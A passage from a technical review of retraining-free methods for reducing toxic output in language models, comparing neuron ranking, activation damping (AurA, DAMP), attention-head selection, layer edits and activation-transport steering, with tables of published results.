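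$$\cos(w, v_i) = \frac{w \cdot v_i}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

and ranks the neurons. The comparison is possible because every layer writes to the same residual stream.

Duan and colleagues apply this method to GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. A search for swearwords alone could miss two of the highest-ranked GPT-2 vectors, one whose top tokens include "delusional" and "hypocritical" and another that promotes "whining", "idiots" and "stupid".

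The probes reach test accuracies above 91% in the four models that Yang and colleagues study and above 94% in the two that Duan and colleagues use. These accuracies are hard to interpret without the class balance. In a set of 63,978 Jigsaw comments that Shaik and colleagues describe, 90.5% are non-toxic, so a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would be 90.5% accurate.

Changing the activations gives better evidence. When Yang and colleagues shifted activations along the probe's direction during generation, toxicity fell in every model they tested. Duan and colleagues multiplied the positive activations of the top-ranked value vectors by 10, and toxicity rose quickly. Doing the same to the lowest-ranked vectors reduced toxicity in Qwen3.

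A vector's high cosine similarity with the probe does not show how often the model uses that vector. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which introduced this use of probes on value vectors, compared GPT-2 before and after DPO. Toxicity fell, but every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Ranking by cosine similarity with the probe would therefore pick out nearly the same neurons before and after DPO.

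To account for use, Yang and colleagues multiply by the activation. A neuron's contribution along the probe is

$$c_i = m_i\,\frac{v_i \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $m_i$ is its average activation over 20 generated tokens, across all the RTP prompts. A neuron with a very toxic value vector that is never active gets a score of zero. A neuron whose vector points away from the probe gets a positive score if its activation is negative, so this measure also catches the cases that an AUROC ranking overlooks.

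### Single neurons are weak signals

All this would be easy if a few neurons responded strongly to toxic text and the rest ignored it. Shaik and colleagues scored the neurons of four models on Jigsaw comments by the same maximum-response method and found nothing so tidy:

| Model | Neurons above 0.50 | Above 0.52 | Above 0.55 | Share of experts at 0.55 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.13% | 7.06% | 3.68% | 67% |
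| BART | 19.91% | 11.57% | 5.85% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1 | 18.64% | 12.78% | 7.08% | 62% |
| Mistral | 22.97% | 16.25% | 9.46% | 59% |

BERT and BART are older models, and BERT was built to analyse text, not to continue it. Most of the neurons that count as experts score barely above chance. Shaik and colleagues call them indistinguishable from chance, which is a slight overstatement. With the 6,090 toxic comments in their data and at least as many non-toxic ones, the standard error is about 0.005, so a neuron at 0.52 has a real but very weak connection to the labels. In the smaller sample that AurA uses, the same neuron would be indistinguishable from chance.

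In the table, 77% to 89% of the neurons score below 0.50, whereas only about half would if they were uninformative. Some shared factor lowers nearly all the scores. Comment length is a plausible explanation, because if the toxic comments are shorter on average, almost every neuron would tend to have a lower maximum on them. In that case, 0.50 isn't the true chance level in this data, and some neurons just below it may be as informative as those just above.

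They argue that whole layers are more reliable than neurons. Their method uses k-means clustering to sort a layer's vectors for all the comments into two groups, without using the labels, and then checks how well the groups match toxic and non-toxic. On Jigsaw, the average AUROC across the four models is 63.3%, against 54.7% for the neuron baseline. On ToxiCN, a set of Chinese posts, the figures are 61.0% and 56.9%. Scoring the layers takes under two minutes per experiment, compared with about an hour for neurons.

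The comparison supports the general point but doesn't measure how much information about toxicity a layer contains. Clustering finds the biggest split in the data, which might be by topic or length. Because it puts each comment in one of two groups, an AUROC of 63% means that about 63 of every 100 comments are grouped correctly in a balanced sample. Probes trained on the labels score much higher, so 63% is closer to a lower limit than to an estimate. The neuron figure is also an average, so it is a poor guide to how well the best neurons detect toxicity.

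A linear probe works well when hardly any single neuron does, possibly because the probe combines many weak signals. If 100 neurons each had an AUROC of 0.55 and their errors were independent, the sum of their standardised responses would have an AUROC of about 0.90. Real neurons' errors are correlated, so it would take more of them. If toxicity is encoded across many neurons in this way, that would be a reason to intervene on directions rather than on individual neurons.

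### Recognising abuse and producing it

Shaik and colleagues also object that the units a language model uses to recognise toxic text, which they call detection experts, may differ from the generation experts that make it produce such text. A model needs to recognise toxic text to summarise it, answer it or decline to continue it. Damping detection experts could therefore make the model worse at language understanding without reducing its toxic output. This objection applies to layers as much as to neurons.

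Correlation on existing text can't distinguish neurons that promote toxic text from neurons that respond to it. When the model reads a comment that ends "you are an idiot", one neuron might become active at "an" and raise the probability of an insult as the next word, while another becomes active at "idiot". Both have higher maximum activations on toxic comments than on harmless ones, so both get a high AUROC and show a large average difference. A bigger calibration set would make these measurements more precise but still wouldn't separate the two kinds of neuron.

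Looking at text that the model writes itself is a partial remedy. For their EigenShift method, Shaik and colleagues let the model generate text, have a classifier mark the toxic tokens, and take the final hidden state $h$ just before each one. They then compare how strongly these states align with each component $u_i$ of the final weight matrix:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[u_i \cdot h \mid \text{toxic}] - \mathbb{E}[u_i \cdot h \mid \text{non-toxic}].$$

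This gets the timing right, because the state comes before the word. But the text leading up to a toxic word is often toxic already, so the state can still reflect toxicity the model has recognised in that text. They also say that EigenShift leaves detection intact. This is nearly guaranteed because the edit changes only the final matrix, which converts the stream into token scores, so the earlier layers process a given text exactly as before. Their before-and-after tests on algebra, logical fallacies and US foreign policy show little loss, but these subjects don't test whether the model can still recognise abuse.

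Changing a unit's activation and measuring the effect on the output gives stronger evidence. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) added a positive offset to the activations of just four neurons associated with sexual content. The model then produced much more sexually explicit text after the neutral opening "I want to" and its equivalents in three other languages. Interventions in the same study lowered average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The first result shows that increasing the four neurons' activations is enough to produce sexually explicit text, but not that the model relies on those neurons without intervention.

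The random control in the AurA experiments also provides causal evidence about the selected neurons as a group, though not about each neuron. Some of them must help produce toxic text, but many may only detect it.

### Choosing attention heads by estimated effect

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, try to build causation into the selection itself. They score attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs its own vector. Inference-Time Intervention, the method they build on, chooses the heads whose outputs allow the most accurate probes. CausalDetox replaces accuracy with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that a text is toxic with the feature present and non-toxic without it:

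$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y_{\text{present}} = 1 \ \text{and}\ Y_{\text{absent}} = 0\big).$$

Suppose we could run 100 prompts twice, once with a head working normally and once with it switched off. If 30 prompts produce toxic output only when the head is on, 50 do so either way and 20 never do, the PNS is 0.30. The head is necessary for toxicity in 30 of the 80 cases that are toxic when it is on, and sufficient in 30 of the 50 cases that are non-toxic when it is off.

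CausalDetox doesn't run this experiment for every head. It estimates a lower bound from labelled sentences, in these steps:

1. Record the output $z_i$ of every head for each sentence $i$.
2. Train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses data, to summarise the activations in 32 numbers, $c_i$. These stand for what the heads have in common, such as the topic and style of the sentence.
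3. For each head, fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from $z_i$ and $c_i$, with weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and error variance $\sigma^2$.
4. Compute the score below and keep the heads with the highest values.

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left(a_i^2 + 2a_i b_i\right), \qquad a_i = \beta \cdot (z_i - \bar{z}), \quad b_i = \gamma \cdot (c_i - \bar{c}).$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's contribution to the predicted label and $b_i$ is the contribution of the shared context. A head scores highly if $a_i$ varies a lot from sentence to sentence, and even higher if $a_i$ rises and falls with $b_i$.

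The score is a regression measure, and its causal meaning depends on the 32 numbers capturing everything relevant that the heads share. The paper explicitly disclaims full causal identification of the language model and presents PNS as a principled way to choose components. It offers some direct support by masking the selected heads one after another. Doing that for all heads would take a lot of compute but is possible, unlike in a medical trial with patients, because anyone can rerun a model with one head switched off.

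For the intervention, CausalDetox adds a vector to the output of each selected head while the model runs. The vector is the average difference between the head's outputs for non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentence, scaled by a chosen strength. A "local" version gives more weight to examples that resemble the current input, on the grounds that a sexist joke and a threat may need different corrections. (A third version fine-tunes the heads, so it falls outside retraining-free methods.)

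The sentence pairs come partly from ParaDetox, which has human rewrites of toxic sentences, and partly from ParaTox, a new set in which the language model Vicuna-13B paraphrased examples from two hate-speech collections. Pairs that keep the meaning fixed are better calibration data than unrelated comments, because a difference in topic is less likely to be mistaken for toxicity. CausalDetox reduces toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods it was compared with, and it selects heads seven times faster. The extra reduction is modest even in the best case, so the speed may be the more useful improvement.

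*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) is more critical of activation-based rankings. It tests rankings by removing neurons in order of their scores. If a ranking is accurate, removing the least relevant neurons first should do little harm to the model's performance, while removing the most relevant first should do a lot. The paper compares rankings by activation and weight size with attribution methods, which work backward from a model's output to estimate each neuron's contribution. Attribution identified dispensable neurons two to four orders of magnitude more accurately than activation, weight size or random choice. It requires backward passes through the network but no change to the weights during the search.

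A second experiment used attribution to choose neurons that, when modified, make a model refuse requests about hate and crime. Changing random neurons in the same layers failed, so the result depended on which neurons were changed and not just on their layer. Yet two attribution methods both worked while sharing only a small fraction of their top neurons, and the one that worked better on LLaMA was the less effective of the two on a Qwen model. Since quite different sets of neurons can produce the same effect, there is reason not to speak of "the" toxic neurons, although refusing a request isn't the same as continuing a sentence without abuse.

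### Early layers or later ones?

The methods disagree most clearly about which layers are linked to toxicity. Beniwal and Singh conclude from activation differences that early MLP layers encode a disproportionate share of toxicity, though this varies between architectures. Causal tracing, which restores single activations in a disrupted run, has also pointed to early layers in GPT2-XL.

Shaik and colleagues find the opposite for detection. In models that generate text, the layers whose clusters best match the labels are about 60% to 80% of the way through, or roughly layers 19 to 26 in a 32-layer model. The final layers do worse, perhaps because they specialise in choosing the next token. These results are rankings, so the differences between the layers' scores may be small.

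For each layer, Duan and colleagues examined the top tokens of the main direction separating 500 toxic sentences from their non-toxic partners. They report that these tokens are mostly obscenities in the middle layers but not in the lower or upper layers. Their printed examples only partly fit this pattern. In Qwen3, which has 28 layers, the directions at layers 21 and 22 give obscenities and the one at layer 27 gives "Conference" and "Broadcasting", but layer 12 gives "ratified" and "municip". In GPT-2, sexual words appear as early as layer 3. Two of the three toxic value vectors they list for Qwen3 are in layer 6. Toxic vectors evidently exist at many depths, even if the average difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences is easiest to interpret in the middle layers.

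Editing experiments bear more directly on what to do. Uppaal and colleagues applied ProFS to different ranges of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, removing two directions from each layer:

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| 1–24 | 49.80% | 46.25 |
| 1–10 | 74.63% | 38.41 |
| 5–15 | 44.81% | 30.06 |
| 10–20 | 32.04% | 30.37 |
| 15–24 | 26.83% | 32.50 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model much more toxic and worse at predicting text. Editing all the layers left toxicity about where it began, so the early edits seem to have cancelled the benefit of the later ones. Editing layers 15–24 reduced toxicity the most, by 44%, but raised perplexity by 9%. Editing layers 10–20 reduced toxicity by 33% and raised perplexity by only 2%, which some users would prefer. These results from the table differ slightly from the paper's conclusion that editing higher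 layers preserves the model best.

Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern with GloSS, their own weight edit, which removes one set of directions from many layers. On Qwen3-14B, including the early layers cut toxicity sharply but greatly increased perplexity. Starting somewhere between layers 8 and 16 kept most of the benefit with a smaller increase in perplexity, though starting too late weakened the effect in smaller Qwen3 models. Unlike the early-layer edits in GPT-2, theirs lowered toxicity. One possible reason is that GloSS discards directions that don't appear toxic, while ProFS takes the top directions of each layer regardless of content. If an early layer barely separates toxic from non-toxic sentences, its top directions will be mostly noise, and removing them damages the model without reducing toxicity.

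Much of the dispute comes from treating measurements of different things as if they measured the same thing. Activation differences show where the model processes toxic and neutral inputs differently, which can be as early as the first layer because a slur and a polite word are different tokens. Clustering shows where toxicity is easiest to identify, after the model has combined words into something like a meaning. A sweep shows where a particular edit reduces toxicity most for the least damage. The findings could all be true if early layers detect offensive words, middle layers combine them with context, and later layers use the result to choose the next token. An early edit would then affect all later layers, including much processing that has nothing to do with abuse. This account fits the results, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

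It also doesn't resolve every conflict. Beniwal and Singh report that suppressing what they located reduced toxicity while preserving language quality. If many of those changes were in early layers, their result is hard to reconcile with the 74.63% above. The size of the change may explain the difference, since scaling some neurons or making a single rank-one edit alters a model less than removing two directions from each of ten layers. The models also differ, and a layer range that works for one is a poor guide to another. For GloSS, Duan and colleagues chose settings that start at layer 6 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 20 in Gemma2-9B.

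## Scaling activations while the model runs

After ranking a model's neurons, researchers still have to decide how many to turn down and by how much. These choices can matter as much as the ranking. When applied to the same ranking of MPT-7B's neurons, one rule nearly halves toxicity with little harm to the model's performance, while another leaves the model unable to predict ordinary English.

### From silencing neurons to damping them

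Suau and colleagues describe three rules. All three use the AUROC ranking and act on $z_m$, the output of one row of a linear layer in the MLP, before any non-linearity.

The simplest rule, Det-zero, sets $z_m = 0$ for the $k$ neurons with the highest AUROC. It adapts an earlier method from the same group, which made a model write about a chosen concept by holding that concept's neurons at the average of their peak values on relevant text. Holding them at zero is meant to suppress the concept instead. In MPT-7B, Det-zero reduced toxicity by a factor of only 1.1 at the best $k$, and silencing many more neurons damaged the model.

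Silencing a neuron also removes any information it carries that is unrelated to abuse. The next rule, DAMP, therefore multiplies the responses of the top $k$ neurons by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This preserves some of the signal, so the rule can cover more neurons before the model breaks. In MPT-7B, halving the responses of up to about 4,000 neurons gave a better trade-off than silencing them. However, DAMP requires tuning both $k$ and $\alpha$ for each model.

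AurA does away with both. It damps every neuron whose AUROC is above 0.5, by an amount that depends on the AUROC:

$$z_m' = \alpha_m z_m, \qquad \alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_m - 0.5).$$

| AUROC | Damping factor | A response of 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 1 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

No neuron in their tests came close to the values in the last row. The smallest factors in the seven models were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Most experts in the models that Shaik and colleagues examined had an AUROC of 0.55 or less, so AurA would reduce their activations by 10% at most.

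This explains the results on MPT-7B, whose toxicity was 0.333 and whose Wikipedia perplexity was 5.98 without any intervention:

| Rule | Neurons changed | Toxicity falls by a factor of | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | all above 0.5 | – | to over 1,000 |
| Det-zero | best $k$ | 1.1 | +0.06 |
| DAMP | all above 0.5 | – | to over 1,000 |
| DAMP | best $k$ and $\alpha$ | 2.3 | +0.92 |
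| AurA | all above 0.5 | 1.8 | +0.34 |

Silencing or halving every neuron above 0.5 destroys the model, because most of those neurons have little to do with toxicity. (The DAMP row presumably uses $\alpha = 0.5$, the best value in the tuned runs, since a factor close to 1 would change almost nothing.) AurA acts on the same neurons without destroying the model. The choice of neurons also matters, as the random control on this model showed.

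Tuned DAMP removes more toxicity than AurA does, but it also raises perplexity more. AurA's advantage is therefore convenience, since it doesn't require a search for two settings on every new model. The paper calls AurA "hyperparameter-free", which is a slight overstatement because someone still chose the calibration comments, the layers and the straight-line formula. AurA also has no strength setting, so users can't adjust it if the result is too mild or too damaging.

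Halving $z_m$ does not halve the neuron's activation, because $z_m$ comes before the non-linearity. With GPT-2's non-linearity, a $z_m$ of 2 gives an activation of 1.95 and a $z_m$ of 1 gives 0.84, which is 43% of the original. When $z_m$ is strongly negative, damping can make a nearly inactive neuron slightly active. For example, halving −3 to −1.5 changes the activation from about −0.004 to −0.10. This change is trivial for a single neuron, but AurA damps a great many neurons.

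It also scales down the outputs of the MLP's second matrix. Each of these "neurons" is one entry of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, so its factor shrinks the layer's whole contribution to that entry. In each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the first matrix has 6,400 outputs and the second has 1,600, for a total of 384,000 candidates across the model.

### Storing the damping in the weights

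A program can apply these factors while the model runs, but it doesn't have to. If a layer computes $z = Wx + b$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the damping factors along its diagonal, then

$$D(Wx + b) = (DW)x + Db.$$

Multiplying row $m$ of $W$ and entry $m$ of $b$ by $\alpha_m$ therefore has the same effect as damping the neuron on every token. Suppose a neuron's row is $(2, -1, 4)$, its bias is 0.5 and its factor is 0.5. For the input $(1, 1, 1)$, the neuron originally outputs 5.5. Scaling changes the row to $(1, -0.5, 2)$ and the bias to 0.25, so the neuron outputs 2.75.

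The edited model is the same size and speed as the original and needs no special software. DExperts, an older decoding-time method, runs two additional language models alongside the main one, so it uses more memory and computation.

Stored this way, AurA is a weight edit, though far from a rank-one edit. The change to the matrix, $(D - I)W$, has a non-zero row for every damped neuron, so its rank can be as high as the number of damped neurons in the layer or the input width, whichever is smaller.

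### The 2024 results

Suau and colleagues tested AurA on seven models, all of which are now old. Toxicity here is the share of 5,000 RTP prompts with at least one toxic continuation. They tuned $k$ for Det-zero separately on each model, and the figures in brackets show the change in Wikipedia perplexity:

| Model | No intervention | Det-zero, best $k$ | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 (−0.17) | 0.289 (−0.96) |
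| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 (−0.01) | 0.180 (+0.52) |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 (−0.01) | 0.243 (+0.24) |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 (+0.06) | 0.187 (+0.34) |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 (+0.06) | 0.240 (+0.26) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 (+1.94) | 0.218 (+1.98) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 (+0.54) | 0.173 (+0.72) |

AurA cut toxicity by more than half on Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. Its weakest result was on GPT-2 XL, the smallest model. GPT-2 XL also has the weakest top experts of the seven models, so scaling them had less effect. AurA still did better there than DExperts, which reached 0.321 and raised perplexity by 1.48.

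AurA reduced toxicity less on Falcon-40B and MPT-30B than on the 7B versions of those models, but it also lowered their TriviaQA scores less. Falcon-40B lost 4.8 points, compared with 15.5 for Falcon-7B, and MPT-30B lost 5.6 points, compared with 9.4 for MPT-7B. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

Scaling activations reduced toxicity proportionally more for non-toxic prompts than for toxic ones. On Falcon-7B, toxicity fell from 0.286 to 0.087 for non-toxic prompts and from 0.737 to 0.522 for toxic ones. Part of this gap arises because the statistic compresses differences near the top of its range. But if the 25 continuations were independent, the chance that a given continuation is toxic would still have fallen by a factor of 3.7 for non-toxic prompts and only 1.8 for toxic ones. The damped model still tends to continue abusive prompts with more abuse.

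The last two rows of the table, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, don't fit the pattern. On both models, the crude rule, Det-zero, removed more toxicity than AurA, and on Mistral-7B it did so with a smaller rise in perplexity. But it also reduced the models' knowledge more, as measured by TriviaQA. Llama 2's score fell from 49.0 to 31.8 with Det-zero and to 46.4 with AurA. Mistral-7B's fell from 59.3 to 52.8 with Det-zero and to 56.7 with AurA. Det-zero would look better on Mistral-7B to a reader who checked only toxicity and perplexity, because neither measures this loss of knowledge.

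### Damping combined with instructions

Falcon-7B-instruct, a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, allows a different test. A developer can place an instruction in front of every prompt (a "pre-prompt") asking for polite text, and a malicious user can ask for the opposite. Suau and colleagues tried 11 polite pre-prompts and 12 hostile ones. These are the average toxicities, computed from their individual results:

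| Pre-prompt | Without AurA | With AurA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.175 |
| Polite (11) | 0.309 | 0.166 |
| Hostile (12) | 0.654 | 0.349 |

Polite pre-prompts alone did little to reduce this model's toxicity, and two of them raised it slightly. AurA alone reduced it much more. Combining AurA with a pre-prompt helped a little more on average, but the effect depended on the wording. The best pre-prompt, which asked for text that Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might have written, brought toxicity down to 0.131. Three others left it higher than AurA alone did.

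The hostile pre-prompts are a harder test because they tell the model to be rude. "Complete the text, but don't say anything nice" raised toxicity to 0.684, and AurA lowered it to 0.272. Given a similar instruction and the opening "Giraffes are", the model's completions without AurA included "stupid" and "ugly", while with AurA it wrote that giraffes are large, hoofed mammals.

In ten of the twelve cases, AurA brought toxicity below 0.385, the original model's level with no pre-prompt. In the other two, the pre-prompt called for unethical, foolish text, which the calibration comments may not represent. Wikipedia perplexity rose moderately, from 12.2 to 13.1. But these results come from one early instruction-tuned model, and its poor response to polite requests makes AurA look better by comparison than it might on a current assistant.

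### A re-test with different numbers

Shaik and colleagues re-implemented all three rules in 2025, as baselines for their own method, EigenShift. Their results for AurA differ a good deal from the original ones:

| Model | Toxicity removed, 2024 | Toxicity removed, re-test | Perplexity change, 2024 | Perplexity change, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 68% | +33% | +210% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 32% | +12% | +32% |
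| Falcon-7B | 53% | 70% | +6% | +14% |
| MPT-7B | 44% | 75% | +6% | +13% |
| GPT-2 XL | 24% | 8% | −3% | −7% |

The biggest discrepancy is in Llama 2's perplexity (19.3 against 7.96). On Mistral-7B, toxicity falls by about a third instead of by a factor of 2.2.

The re-test's results for the other two rules are even worse. Det-zero raises perplexity to 43,517 on Llama 2 and 43,491 on Mistral-7B, while DAMP raises it to 742 and 439. In the 2024 paper, Det-zero raised Mistral-7B's perplexity by only 0.54 points. The results probably differ because the re-test intervened on every neuron above the AUROC threshold. The expert-finding procedure in its appendix collects all such neurons and has no step for choosing the best $k$. This matches the untuned rows of the MPT-7B ablation, where both rules pushed perplexity over 1,000. The re-test therefore confirms what the 2024 paper had already reported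 about untuned settings, and is not evidence against the tuned versions. EigenShift was tuned, since its reported Llama 2 result matches the best of 33 settings in the appendix.

Differences in $k$ can't explain AurA's discrepancies, because AurA has no $k$ to tune. The re-test probably counted toxic continuations instead of prompts, which usually makes the same improvement look larger. This could help explain the larger reductions in toxicity on Llama 2, Falcon-7B and MPT-7B, but it makes the smaller reductions on Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL harder to explain.

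The text used to measure perplexity also differed. Unmodified GPT-2 XL scores 29.07 in one paper and 22.14 in the other. But the scores for unmodified Mistral-7B (6.24 and 6.26) and Llama 2 (5.98 and 6.23) are close, so a different sample of Wikipedia can hardly explain a jump to 19.3.

The re-implementation may have damped the neurons harder, which would explain the perplexity results. AurA moves perplexity in the same direction in both papers for all five models, but in four of them the re-test's change is two to three times as large. The calibration data could be responsible. Shaik and colleagues used a larger sample of Jigsaw comments in their analysis of experts, and a change in comment length can shift nearly every factor at once. A difference in which layers the code damps, or at which point, could also be responsible.

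Llama 2 may be less tolerant of damping. It also had the largest rise in perplexity in the original paper, so somewhat stronger damping might be enough to severely degrade it. This doesn't explain why toxicity fell less and perplexity rose more on Mistral-7B. Both groups have released their code, and comparing the damping factors neuron by neuron would probably answer the question in an afternoon.

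### Damping in a gated MLP

Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, the two models on which AurA loses to Det-zero, are also the only two of the seven with gated MLPs. In such a layer, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, $m = f(g)\,u$, where $g$ comes from a "gate" matrix and $u$ from an "up" matrix. Suau and colleagues treat the outputs of both matrices as separate neurons and damp both, along with the outputs of the "down" matrix that follows. The damped activation is

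$$m' = f(\alpha_g\, g)\;\alpha_u\, u.$$

The gated neuron in the earlier example has $g = 2$, $u = -3$ and an activation of about −5.3. If both factors are 0.5, its new activation is $0.73 \times (-1.5) \approx -1.1$, or 21% of the original. In an ungated GPT-2 layer, the same factor leaves 43%. With two factors of 0.9, which are much more common, the gated neuron keeps 79% of its activation and the ungated one keeps 89%. AurA's formula doesn't adjust for this difference, so the same AUROC leads to stronger damping in a gated layer whenever the rule selects both halves of a neuron.

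This could explain why AurA raised perplexity by 33% on Llama 2 and 12% on Mistral-7B, but by only about 6% on Falcon-7B and MPT-7B. Whether it also explains Det-zero's success is less clear. Setting either half of a gated neuron to zero silences the whole neuron, so the effect is predictable, but that alone doesn't make silencing better. The best DAMP factor for Mistral-7B was also 0, which makes DAMP the same as Det-zero, while 0.5 was a good compromise for other models. Suau and colleagues point to the architecture as an important difference but leave the question open.

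Later tests by the same research group provide some evidence against this explanation. AurA raised perplexity by only about 1.5% on Gemma2-2B and 5% on Llama3-8B, which also have gated MLPs. If multiplying the two factors were the whole problem, those models should have degraded too. Llama 2 and Mistral-7B also differ from the Falcon and MPT models in training data and other design choices, any of which could matter.

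A direct test would take little compute. It would compare damping only the up matrix, which multiplies the activation by exactly $\alpha_u$, with damping only the gate and with damping both. Until someone runs this test, the double damping is only a plausible explanation.

### Scaling in selected layers, and in models that see images

AurA damps neurons in every layer, while Beniwal and Singh's two frameworks, Meow2X and TRNE, intervene only in layers and neurons selected using differences in activation. The frameworks scale activations at inference time or make rank-one weight edits, without gradient descent.

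Limiting the intervention to a few layers could reduce the damage it does to the model. A change to an early layer alters the input to every layer after it, and Shaik and colleagues blame this kind of disruption for much of the damage that neuron-level methods do. But Beniwal and Singh trace much of the toxicity to early MLP layers, where a change affects more of the layers that follow. Testing whether scaling a few early neurons does less harm than AurA's mild damping throughout the model would require running both methods on the same model, with the same prompts and at matched perplexity.

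*SGM* (2025) also uses proportional damping, but in models that accept images as well as text, where a harmless sentence and an offensive picture may together lead to a toxic reply. It multiplies each selected neuron's activation by its own factor at the point where the model has combined the two inputs, and leaves the other neurons and the weights unchanged.

### Moving activations instead of shrinking them

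Multiplying an activation by a factor pulls it towards zero, and zero isn't necessarily where activations on non-toxic text lie. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, use this as the starting point for Linear-AcT. It replaces the factor with a map that has both a slope and an offset:

$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta.$$

To fit the map for one neuron, the method takes the neuron's average response to each toxic and each non-toxic sentence, sorts the two lists, and pairs their values in order, from lowest to highest. It then uses ordinary least squares, which has a closed-form solution, to choose the $\omega$ and $\beta$ that bring the mapped toxic values as close as possible to their non-toxic partners. AurA is the special case with $\omega = \alpha_m$ and $\beta = 0$.

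Suppose a neuron outputs 11, 13 and 15 on three toxic sentences and 10, 11 and 12 on three harmless ones. The fitted map is $T(a) = 0.5a + 4.5$, which turns the toxic values into 10, 11 and 12. The AUROC of the neuron's original outputs is 0.83, so AurA would multiply the toxic values by 1/3, giving 3.7, 4.3 and 5. These are far below the neuron's outputs on either kind of text, and later layers may handle them badly. If all six original outputs were 10 lower, AurA would do nearly as well as the fitted map. The offset therefore matters more when a neuron normally operates far from zero.

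Linear-AcT differs from AurA in some other ways too:

- It fits one layer at a time and runs the model again with the earlier maps in place, so each map accounts for the changes before it.
- It can leave alone any activation outside the range that the toxic calibration sentences covered, and does so by default when the aim is to suppress something.
- It has a strength setting $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, which mixes the original and mapped values.

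Like AurA, the map can be merged into a neighbouring linear layer so that it adds no computation while the model runs. This only works if the map applies to every activation value, which means giving up the range restriction.

The 2024 paper includes a direct comparison with AurA, using one set of 1,000 RTP prompts per run and counting toxic continuations. It also tests Mean-AcT, a simpler version that keeps $\omega = 1$ and only adds the difference between the two averages:

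| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unmodified | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, unmodified | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| AurA | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT, which moves activations, removes more toxicity than AurA, which damps them. On Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT reduces toxicity by a factor of 7.5, compared with 2.0 for AurA, and a language model acting as judge rated 4.1% of outputs toxic with Linear-AcT and 9.0% with AurA. The advantage is smaller on Llama3-8B. In both models, AurA does less damage to performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, so it may still suit someone who mainly wants to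 preserve knowledge.

The comparison slightly favours the newer methods, because Rodríguez and colleagues report each method in the type of layer where it worked best. On Gemma2-2B that meant normalisation layers for the AcT methods and MLP layers for AurA, so some of the gain may come from the choice of layer. Still, Mean-AcT, which only shifts activations, does as well as Linear-AcT, which shifts and scales them, and better than AurA, which only scales them. This suggests that most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the shift.

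*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, a later method that keeps the slope and offset of these maps but fits all the layers together by gradient descent, with the model's own weights frozen. That puts it in the middle grade of "retraining-free". Using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced toxic continuations on Gemma2-2B from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Linear-AcT reduced them to 1.60%. It also reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on two Qwen models and about as much on DeepSeek-7B. Fitting LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

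A penalty in the fitting procedure can make LinEAS leave most activations untouched. On Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of them kept the reduction in toxicity while perplexity and MMLU both improved. AurA damps every neuron that scores above chance, and this result suggests that much of that may be unnecessary. (Simply asking the model to continue in a non-toxic way, a baseline in the same tests, raised Qwen-7B's toxicity from 3.92% to 6.80%.)

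A single shift per layer may not suit every kind of toxic text. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) introduces CHaRS, which sorts activations into clusters, pairs toxic clusters with non-toxic ones, and moves each activation by a blend of the resulting shifts. The paper reports up to 43% less toxicity than Linear-AcT. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested CHaRS on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B and found it statistically equivalent to Mean-AcT in all eight tests planned in advance. The blending weights hardly varied between activations, so nearly every activation got the same shift.

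A sharper variant with 32 clusters did improve on a plain shift, leaving 37% to 39% less toxicity on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite. The advantage remained when the weights were compressed to 8 or 4 bits. The gain also appeared with two other classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma. Makarov notes that the plain shift, at the strength used here, already removed 76% to 85% of the toxicity, so the further reductions apply to the remaining 15% to 24%.

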